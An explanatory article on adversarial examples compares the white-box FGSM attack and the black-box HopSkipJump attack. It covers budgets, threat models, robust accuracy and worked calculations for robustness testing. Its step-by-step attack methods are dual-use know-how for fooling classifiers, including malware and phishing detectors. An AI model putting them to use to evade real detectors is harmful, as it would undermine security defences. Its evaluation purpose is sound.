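# FGSM and HopSkipJump: a white-box and a black-box adversarial attack compared

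## What an adversarial example is and how its size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The change is usually called the perturbation. In the standard case, an attacker alters a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labeled the photograph correctly then gives it a different label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported such examples in deep neural networks and named them. Simpler models have the same weakness, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, traces cases in spam filters back to 2004.

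An attack is a method for finding adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the model's parameters to compute a perturbation in a single step. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced HopSkipJump, which needs only the labels that the model returns and works towards a small perturbation by trying hundreds or thousands of inputs. Both attacks have the same aim, and the same few quantities describe how well each has done.

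### The classifier and its loss

A classifier is a function that takes a vector x of d numbers and returns one score for each class. Its label for x is the class with the highest score. For an image, the numbers are brightness values, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, has colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so d is 3,072. Pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, are commonly 224 by 224 pixels, so d is 150,528.

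The loss measures how bad the classifier's answer is on one labelled input. When the classifier's scores are probabilities, a common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to lower the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack as holding the weights fixed and looking for a perturbation of limited size that, when added to the input, raises the loss.

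Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which has one entry per weight. The search for an adversarial example can use the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises, so the loss goes up when a value with a positive entry is brightened slightly or one with a negative entry is darkened slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, computes this gradient with about as little computation, but it requires the weights, so someone who sees only the model's answers cannot use it.

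### Where the label changes

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches from one class to another. Chen and colleagues use a number, S, to describe where the attacker's input lies relative to this boundary. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, S is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class. In a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label, S is the score of that label minus the highest score among the other classes. In both cases, the attack succeeds when S is positive, and S is zero on the boundary.

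Suppose a classifier gives a picture 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for truck. For an untargeted attack, S is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. For a targeted attack that must produce the label truck, S is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. Any perturbation that produces the label truck also succeeds as an untargeted attack, so the smallest targeted perturbation is at least as large as the smallest untargeted one, and often much larger. With only two classes, they are the same size.

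### Distances and budgets

The L-infinity distance between two inputs is the largest change to any one value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker's budget, written epsilon, is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in one of these distances.

L-infinity budgets for images are usually written as fractions of 255, because a digital image normally stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 rescales the values to between 0 and 1, so one brightness level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight levels. A red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since a valid image can't have values below 0.

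This is still the usual budget on CIFAR-10; *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses it, for example. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, uses 4/255 on ImageNet. Budgets can be much bigger for simpler pictures. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.25, or about 64 levels, because each pixel records little more than ink or no ink and people can easily read the altered digits.

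Copying settings from one paper into another program can cause errors because the same budget appears as 8 in some charts, 8/255 in most text and 0.031 in code. The scale of the inputs matters too. The best-known picture of an FGSM attack has an epsilon of 0.007, which corresponds to one brightness level after the attacked network, GoogLeNet, has converted pixel values to its own range. On inputs from 0 to 1, 0.007 is nearly two levels.

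L2 budgets are harder to picture. A common one for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which comes to about 0.009 per value, or a little over two levels, when spread evenly over 3,072 values. The attacker may also put the entire change into a single value and shift it by half of the full range, which an L-infinity budget of 8/255 rules out. Conversely, moving every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Because each budget permits changes that the other forbids, a result for one distance does not establish the same result for the other.

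Neither distance describes well what real attackers can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call such limits highly restrictive and give the example of malware, whose author can change the program by any amount as long as it still works. They still defend the distances, because a precise limit makes a claim of robustness testable, and a model that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic limits. A model that withstands the small changes may still fail under the looser limits.

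### A classifier with four inputs

For most networks nobody can say exactly how far the nearest adversarial example is. For a linear classifier it takes one division, which makes a small one useful for checking what an attack has found. Take four inputs and the score

f(x) = w·x + b, with w = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and b = −0.25.

The classifier assigns class A when the score f(x) is positive and class B when it is negative. The input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) scores 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.40, so it is labeled A. The boundary is the set of points where f is zero, and the attacker must lower the score by 0.40 to reach it.

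An L-infinity limit of epsilon lets the attacker change each input value by up to epsilon, regardless of how much the others change. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker changes every value by the full epsilon, decreasing it where the weight is positive and increasing it where the weight is negative. This lowers the score by epsilon × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 4 × epsilon. The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of w, which adds up the weights without their signs. The boundary is therefore 0.40/4 = 0.10 away in L-infinity distance.

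An L2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes to the four values, so it is best to make larger changes where the weights are large. The best direction is directly opposite w. A step of length r in that direction lowers the score by r times the L2 norm of w, which is √(4 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = √5.5, or about 2.345. The boundary is therefore 0.40/2.345 = 0.171 away.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Score |
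|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Original input | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Nearest boundary point in L-infinity | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Nearest boundary point in L2 (rounded) | 0.355 | 0.473 | 0.564 | 0.536 | 0 |

Each point is the nearest to the original under only one of the two distances. The second point is closer in L2 distance, at 0.171 compared with 0.20 for the first. But it changes one value by 0.145, while the first changes no value by more than 0.10.

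Both results are cases of a general formula given in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022). The Lp distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)| divided by the Lq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so q is 1 when p is infinite and 2 when p is 2. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, point to Hölder's inequality as the reason. By this inequality, a perturbation can change w·x by at most its Lp size times the Lq norm of w, so no perturbation smaller than |f(x)| divided by that norm can bring the score to zero.

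The effect of a small change depends mostly on its direction. Darkening all four values by 0.10, the same L-infinity size as the successful perturbation, only lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.30, because the changes to the second and fourth values push it back up. Random noise is mostly ineffective for the same reason, since its effects on the score largely cancel out. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06, measured on the same scale, reduced accuracy to zero.

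The effect of a change also depends on the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if n weights have average magnitude m, an L-infinity change of epsilon can move the score by epsilon × m × n, which grows with n even though no single value changes by more than epsilon. In the small example m is 1. A linear classifier with the same average weight magnitude and 3,072 inputs could have a score of 40, a hundred times larger, and a change of about 0.013 per value, or just over three brightness levels, would reduce it to zero.

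The division no longer works for real networks because they are not linear. Finding the exact smallest perturbation is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes, and it takes a prohibitive amount of computation for large networks trained in the normal way. The size of a successful perturbation found by an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true distance, and a better attack may well find a smaller one.

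The gap can be wide. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured one small CIFAR-10 network with several attacks and expressed the average L2 perturbation as a share of the image's own length. Their method, DeepFool, needed 3.0%, the earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues 3.9%, and FGSM 13%. The network was the same each time. (The comparison is a little hard on FGSM, which changes every value by the same amount and makes no attempt to keep the L2 length down.)

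### From one input to a test set

Testers commonly summarize an attack's results on many inputs in one of two ways. They can fix a perturbation budget and report the success rate, which is the share of inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example within that budget. Or they can have the attack search for the smallest perturbation that works on each input, and report the median size of the perturbations it finds.

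If an attack on five images finds smallest L-infinity distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.20, the median is 0.03, and the success rate at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) is 60%. The mean is 0.062, about twice the median, mostly because of the image at 0.20. The success rate and the median both summarize the same list of distances. The success rate at any budget is the share of distances within that budget, and the median is roughly the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. A curve of success rate against budget shows the whole list, and Carlini and colleagues recommend drawing one. A single success rate or median leaves out most of the list, and neither can be calculated from the other.

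Robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, follows from the success rate. Chen and colleagues give the relation:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate),

where clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. The formula holds only if the tester counts success over the inputs that the model got right to begin with. Take 1,000 test images, of which the model classifies 900 correctly, and an attack that turns 540 of those 900 into errors. The success rate is 60%, and robust accuracy is 0.90 × 0.40 = 36%, which matches the 360 images still right. A tester who also counts the 100 original errors as successes gets a rate of 64%, and the formula then gives 32.4%, which is wrong because it charges the model twice for the same mistakes.

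Papers differ on whether the model must classify an image correctly before the attack, which matters when comparing success rates. Chen and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does the same for its robust models and lists the number of images used for each result, 8,706 for one CIFAR-10 model and 8,174 for another. Carlini and colleagues observe that some authors count any change of label, even if the original label was wrong.

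A robust accuracy also means little without its distance and budget. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness testing, lists ten publicly ranked CIFAR-10 models whose robust accuracy ranges from 43.21% to 70.69% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* reports 87.28% for a CIFAR-10 model at an L2 budget of 0.5, but the higher figure doesn't show that this model is safer, because the distance and budget are different. The model's clean accuracy is 95.51%, so solving the formula for the attack's success rate gives about 8.6%.

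A statement of robust accuracy should also name the attack used. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, and every miss counts in the model's favour, so measured robust accuracy can only be too high. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* addresses this by reporting accuracy under FGSM and several stronger attacks separately, along with a combined figure that counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly both unaltered and under every one of those attacks.

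## Deciding what the attacker is assumed to know

To make a robust accuracy interpretable, the tester has to report the threat model, a description of the assumed attacker, along with the distance, the budget and the name of the attack. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. No classifier is robust to an attacker who may replace the whole image or overwrite the weights. A defender who hasn't specified a threat model can also dismiss any successful attack by saying that no real attacker could have carried it out.

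*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) specifies its attacker well. The attacker wants the model to output either any wrong label or a particular one, acts only after training, and may add a perturbation of limited size. The attacker knows the architecture, parameters, defence, loss and gradients, but can't alter the training data, the training procedure or the parameters. Some applications need a narrower goal. For example, the maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

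A query-based attack also needs a limit on the number of queries, which *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists alongside limits on computation and time. This limit can determine whether the attack succeeds. When Chen and colleagues ran untargeted HopSkipJump on a CIFAR-10 network, the median L2 perturbation was 0.56 after 1,000 queries per image and 0.21 after 5,000. At the common L2 budget of 0.5, the attack therefore fails on most images with 1,000 queries and succeeds on most with 5,000.

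### Four levels of access

According to a diagram in the HopSkipJump paper, a white-box attacker can access the whole model, a score-based attacker only the output layer, and a decision-based attacker only the predicted label. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses a scale that also includes "no-box" attackers, who have no direct access to the target.

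An attacker with the model's full parameters can compute the gradients that FGSM requires. They can also run a private copy of the model as often as they like, so they can use attacks that need only scores or labels too.

An attacker who sees scores can tell whether a small change helped. If a slight change to a few pixels lowers the classifier's score for "cat" from 0.60 to 0.59, the attacker learns something about which direction to go in. An attacker who sees only labels gets "cat" both times. With a full list of scores, the attacker can calculate the quantity S, which is positive when an attack succeeds, but a label is only enough to work out its sign, which is what HopSkipJump uses. Many commercial interfaces fall in between and return scores for a few top classes, as Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, their survey of 164 black-box attacks.

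An attacker with no access gets no feedback before the real attempt. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone writing malware to get past a victim's detector that they can't query. Carlini (2021) also lists malware detection as a setting where the attacker has almost no query access and doesn't know the model or the features it uses. Such an attacker usually has to prepare the input on a substitute model and hope it works on the target.

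More access can't make the best possible attack worse, since an attacker can ignore the extra information. But published attacks that use more information don't always do better. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to an interface that returns only the top class's score, and ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. An existing attack that used only the label mostly did better. A tester who picks a score-based attack because the interface returns scores may underestimate the danger.

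The NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attackers by knowledge and treats query access as a separate capability. It defines a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker as having little or none. A grey-box attacker is in between, and may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. By that wording, someone who downloads a model's weights and runs FGSM without having seen the training data is a grey-box attacker. Yet the guide's section on white-box attacks includes FGSM and requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters. This second definition fits FGSM better, because the attack does not use the training data.

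The labels "white-box" and "black-box" can hide important differences in what the attacker knows. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines a "translucent-box" attacker, who knows exactly how the defender trained the model but not the resulting parameters. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) points out that much work described as black-box assumes the attacker knows the model's architecture and uses it to build stand-in models. Listing what the attacker has is safer than relying on a label.

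### What each attack requires

Goodfellow and colleagues define the FGSM perturbation as

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ the parameters, x the input and y its label. The attacker needs everything on the right-hand side, and also the architecture, which determines how the parameters act on the input. If the true label is unknown, an untargeted attack can use the model's own label for the unaltered input.

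*Security-First AI* (2025) includes preprocessing in what a white-box attacker knows. If a service shrinks each photograph before classifying it, the attacker can't simply add a perturbation computed for the small picture to the large one. The attacker has to carry the gradient back through the shrinking step or account for it some other way.

An attacker who knows everything about a model may still have no usable gradient. Rounding the inputs, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so FGSM has no direction to follow. *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, part of the documentation for the HEART testing library, describes white-box attacks as the worst case for a defender but warns that they can still fail.

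HopSkipJump needs no gradient from the target. Chen and colleagues even built a non-differentiable target for it, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that received black-and-white versions of the images. But the attack makes several demands on the interface:

- **Freely chosen numeric inputs.** The attacker must be able to submit noisy images and blends of two pictures. This is easy with image files but hard with malware, where an arbitrary change to the numbers describing a program may not correspond to any working program.
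- **A starting input that already has a suitable label.** For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues mixed noise into the original until the label changed. For targeted attacks, they started from another image that already had the wanted label.
- **Mostly consistent answers.** The attack finds the decision boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, so a wrong answer can send it into the wrong half. The search became unstable against a defence that took a majority vote over random points near the input, and the researchers had to make it less precise.
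- **Many answers close to the boundary.** Chen and colleagues allowed up to 25,000 queries per image in their main experiments and 50,000 against defended models. They note that the attack may fail if the service limits queries near the boundary or answers "unknown" when its confidence is low.

| Requirement | FGSM | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameters | Both | Neither |
| Preprocessing | Known, with a way to carry the gradient through it | Can stay unknown, since the target applies it to every query |
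| Gradient | Available and informative | Not needed |
| Loss | Needed | Not needed |
| Label | The original label, or the wanted one | The original label, or the wanted one |
| Control over the input | Small changes to every value | Any numeric input within the valid range |
| Starting point | The original input | The original and an input that already has a suitable label |
| Answers from the target | None while preparing the attack | A label for each query, mostly consistent |
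| Queries per input | None while preparing the attack | Often thousands |

HopSkipJump is called "black-box" because it assumes the attacker knows little about the model, but it also assumes they can query it many times. Someone who has stolen the weights can prepare an FGSM example offline and send the target a single input. A HopSkipJump attacker needs the target to keep answering thousands of similar queries. Suya and colleagues describe a case where this is easy because the model runs on the attacker's own computer, inside a secure enclave that hides the parameters but allows unlimited queries. Many online services, however, limit queries or charge for them.

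### Models that are only partly hidden

Many companies adapt a public model with private data, a step called fine-tuning. An attacker can download the public part, often called the backbone, but doesn't have the finished classifier. The attacker therefore can't compute the classifier's loss, which FGSM in its usual form requires. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) replaced that loss with one that needs only the backbone. Their attack alters the image in repeated gradient steps so that the backbone's internal description of it moves away from that of the original. It doesn't need the private data or the list of classes.

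They tested the idea on 352 classifiers built from 21 public backbones. The attack came close to white-box performance and clearly beat a black-box attack. But they gave the black-box attack only 10 queries per image, while they cite 1,000 to 100,000 for such methods in their own review. That comparison is therefore weak, and we can't tell from it how the backbone attack compares with HopSkipJump at its usual number of queries. Still, the results show that keeping the last stage of training private may protect a model very little.

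An attack's success also depends on how much the target was fine-tuned. A second method from Arakelyan and colleagues used substitute classifiers fine-tuned from the same backbone. It worked much less well when the target's owner had retrained all the weights than when the owner had trained only the final layers. A targeted attack is harder to build from the backbone alone because the attacker doesn't know the private classes. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) addresses this problem.

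A model inside a phone app can look like a black box even though the file on the phone contains all its parameters. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, searched 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 models in TensorFlow Lite, a format for running models on phones. The format offers no way to compute gradients, and existing tools could convert only 16 of the models (6.6%) to one that does. The researchers' own tool converted 92.6%. Their attacks succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for earlier attacks that relied on substitute models, and used perturbations a hundred times smaller. Because software could make gradients available for most of these models, a threat model for an app should assume that attackers have the weights.

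If an interface returns probabilities, an attacker using it is score-based. HopSkipJump still works there, but it uses only the label. If it fails, an attack that uses the probabilities may still succeed, so the tester should try both kinds.

### Should a test assume that secrets are known?

The owner of a hidden model can test it as an insider or as an outsider. The main argument for testing as an insider is Kerckhoffs's principle, which comes from cryptography and dates from 1883. It holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works, as long as the key is secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers and consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence can stay secret, even when the attacker is supposed to have only black-box access.

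They do allow some secrets, but the owner should generally be able to replace a secret easily if it leaks, and attackers should not be able to extract information about it through queries. Random numbers drawn anew for each input can qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A model's weights meet neither condition well, because replacing them requires retraining and an attacker can use the model's answers to train a substitute that behaves similarly.

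Another reason to assume white-box access is that some testers want to know how a system behaves in the worst case, whether or not anyone will attack it. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search may find it. A tester searching for such failures should use every advantage available, including the gradients.

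Critics reply that such tests overstate what outsiders can do. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real-world systems, because companies guard their parameters closely, and says that limiting the query rate can counter most black-box attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a stronger case about network intrusion detectors, arguing that outsiders can neither see their gradients nor query them as a service, and that attackers can't freely change the features of network traffic because those features depend on one another.

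Evidence from actual attacks gives the critics some support. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given adversarial examples low priority. In one of their cases, described in the NIST guide, they found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. These examples were made by simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

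However, that sample contains only pages about which the detector was unsure, so it would have missed any page that the detector confidently misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks are often highly confident in their wrong answers to FGSM examples. The case therefore shows that attackers use simple tricks, but it doesn't rule out optimized attacks.

I think the critics' argument about priorities is stronger. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that most real applications may not immediately need robust models, because other design choices can reduce the risk. A company could accept that and still want a full-access test to learn how much its security depends on those other choices.

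### What the results allow a tester to conclude

If FGSM succeeds, the model has adversarial examples within the stated budget, and someone with the weights can find them in one step. This doesn't show whether someone without the weights could find them. If FGSM fails, the tester has learned only that one simple attack failed.

Carlini and colleagues say that robustness under a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. *Security-First AI* seems to disagree, warning that defences that are strong in a white-box setting may not be robust in a black-box one. Whether robustness carries over depends on how thorough the white-box test was. An attacker with full access can also run HopSkipJump on a private copy, so a model that withstands every full-access attack must withstand HopSkipJump within the same budget. But a model that has withstood only gradient-based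 attacks may still be vulnerable to HopSkipJump.

A successful HopSkipJump attack on the live service is direct evidence that outsiders could do the same, provided they can send the same kinds of input and as many queries. A failed attack is evidence only about the number of queries and the starting inputs tested. Someone who has a good substitute model or can see the model's scores might still succeed. If the tester attacked an offline copy without the service's preprocessing or query limits, the result applies to the copy and may not hold for the live service.

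A usable report on a hidden model might read: "Of 900 images that the service classified correctly, untargeted HopSkipJump changed the label of 630 within an L-infinity distance of 8/255, using labels only and at most 5,000 queries per image." A reader who knows the service blocks accounts after 500 queries can see that the 70% success rate probably overstates what one account could achieve with this attack.

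## Running FGSM

A tester who has the model's weights needs only two computations to run FGSM. A forward pass gives the loss, and a backward pass gives its gradient with respect to the input. The attack then moves every input value by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of that value's gradient entry:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

### Where the sign comes from

Write g for the gradient of the loss at x. For a small perturbation η, the loss is approximately

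J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g_dη_d.

This approximation is called linearising the loss, because it treats the loss as if it kept the slope it has at x. FGSM picks the η that makes the right-hand side as large as possible while no entry of η exceeds ε in size. An L-infinity limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can maximise each product gᵢηᵢ on its own. The product is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, which makes it ε|gᵢ|. Adding up all the products gives the predicted gain in loss:

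ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁,

or the budget times the L1 norm of the gradient.

A value with a small gradient entry moves as far as one with a large entry, as with the linear classifier in the first section. Under an L2 limit, the best step would be ε · g/‖g‖₂, and the predicted gain would be ε‖g‖₂.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the L-infinity limit because of how cameras and files store images. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not change when every value changes by less than that.

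In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wanted label t and tries to lower it, so the sign in front of the step changes:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t)).

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied this form repeatedly in small steps, targeting the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. They wanted more interesting errors on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another.

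Neither form guarantees success. The attacker has to run the model on x' to find out whether the label has changed.

### A run on the four-input classifier

The small classifier from the first section has weights (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and gives the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) a score f of 0.40, which means class A. FGSM requires a loss, so we define the probability of class A as 1/(1 + e^(−f)), the usual choice for two classes. This probability is 0.599, and the loss is −ln 0.599 = 0.513.

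The gradient of this loss is −(1 − 0.599) times the weights, or about (−0.80, 0.40, −0.20, 0.20). Its signs are (−, +, −, +), so FGSM lowers the first and third values and raises the other two.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Score | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.513 | A |
| FGSM, ε = 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.654 | A |
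| FGSM, ε = 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.62 | −0.08 | 0.734 | B |

The boundary is 0.10 away, so the attack fails with a budget of 0.08 and succeeds with 0.12. With the larger budget, the attack goes 0.02 further than necessary because FGSM always uses the whole budget. Someone who wants the smallest successful perturbation has to repeat the attack with different budgets.

For ε = 0.12, the formula predicts a gain in loss of 0.12 × 1.605 = 0.193, and the actual gain is 0.221. The prediction is slightly off because the loss curves. Still, no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more, because the score is linear and the loss rises whenever the score falls. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for this kind of model, logistic regression. Their model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

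### Why small changes add up

The predicted gain ε‖g‖₁ grows with the number of inputs, just as the change in a linear classifier's score does.

A comparison with random noise shows how much the signs matter. If the attacker tosses a coin to choose whether to add or subtract ε for each value, the typical change in the linearised loss is ε‖g‖₂. In the four-input example, the change from FGSM is 4/2.345, or about 1.7, times as large. If all gradient entries have the same size, the ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Real gradients are uneven, so the actual ratios are smaller.

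Training a model on images with random noise added does little to protect it against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits after randomly adding or subtracting epsilon at every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

### The error rates of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on models with no defence. The table gives each model's error rate on the altered test images and its average confidence in its wrong answers.

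| Model | Images | Budget | Error rate | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The softmax classifier is a linear model with ten classes. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. The units of an RBF (radial basis function) network respond strongly only near particular points, so the network assigns low confidence to inputs far from those points.

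The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applied to preprocessed inputs, whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The budget was therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range, so the result isn't comparable with modern ones at 8/255.

In the well-known ImageNet example, GoogLeNet stops recognising a panda after each input value changes by 0.007. The example covers only one picture, so it gives no error rate.

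Averaging several models didn't help much either. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% on MNIST when the attack took all twelve into account.

### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. When Szegedy and colleagues reported these examples in 2013, a common guess was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear and have overfitted their training data. But a linear model with enough inputs also has adversarial examples, because many small changes add up, and popular network units are linear over large regions because that makes networks easier to train. If networks are nearly linear, an attack derived from a linear approximation should work on them, and FGSM did.

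"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested one picture of a 4 by moving it along the FGSM direction with different values of epsilon. The network's ten raw scores were nearly piecewise linear in epsilon, and the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range of values. If adversarial examples lay in tiny isolated pockets, as the nonlinear explanation suggested, the labels should have kept changing.

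Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) provide the best later evidence for and against this explanation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They found that at small budgets the loss is often linear enough that FGSM's examples are close to those of a stronger attack with many steps. At larger budgets the linear approximation fails. Some of the successful perturbations they found pointed against the gradient, so the approximation would have predicted a lower loss. Perturbations aligned less well with the gradient as they grew.

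They also started the stronger attack from many random points around the same image. The runs ended with similar losses but about as far apart as random points within the budget. If the loss were linear, every run would have ended at the same corner.

Linearity therefore explains well why one quick step does so much damage at small budgets, but it doesn't account for everything that stronger attacks find. It also doesn't mean that networks have to be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with a hidden layer can represent a function that resists small perturbations, which a linear model can't do. Mądry and colleagues later trained networks that resisted many such perturbations.

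### Choosing the settings

FGSM has one main setting, the budget, and a tester should try several values. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an undefended image classifier, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the model's accuracy at the smallest budgets, starting at 2 brightness levels out of 255. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to 32 levels. It fell to almost zero at 128, but people can't recognise the pictures at that level either, so errors at such budgets reveal little about the model.

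Very large budgets are still useful for checking the test itself. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can keep a high accuracy. If measured accuracy stays high, the attack isn't working. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

The choice between the true label and the model's predicted label matters only for inputs that the model misclassifies. On those inputs, attacking the predicted label pushes the model away from its mistake and may restore the correct label, which would inflate the measured accuracy under attack. Testers can avoid this by attacking only correctly classified inputs or by using the true label.

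After the step, the attacker has to clip the values to the valid range. Black pixels can't get darker and white ones can't get brighter, so pictures with large black or white areas change less in total than they would without clipping.

Saving the adversarial image as an ordinary image file rounds each value to a whole brightness level. A budget of 8/255 is exactly 8 levels, so rounding doesn't affect a full step. But a budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, and rounding turns a full step into 8, slightly more than the budget allows.

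Many models first subtract an average from the input and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the tester adds 8/255 after this step, the original picture changes by only 2/255, and the model looks more robust than it is. The safest approach is to treat the rescaling as the model's first layer and compute the gradient with respect to the original pixel values.

### How a single step fails

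FGSM measures the slope once, at the original input, and then takes the largest step allowed. On a curved loss it can go too far. Take a classifier with a single input and suppose that raising the input by t changes the score to

0.40 − 10t + 50t²,

where a negative score means the attack has succeeded. At t = 0 the score falls steeply, so FGSM raises the input. With a budget of 0.16, the linear approximation predicts a score of −1.20, but the actual score is 0.08 and the attack fails. Half that step would have given −0.08 and succeeded.

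A success rate that falls as the budget grows is a sign of this kind of overshooting. A perfect attack would never do worse with a larger budget, since every smaller perturbation is still allowed. The tester can also try a quarter, a half and three quarters of each failed step to see whether any changes the label.

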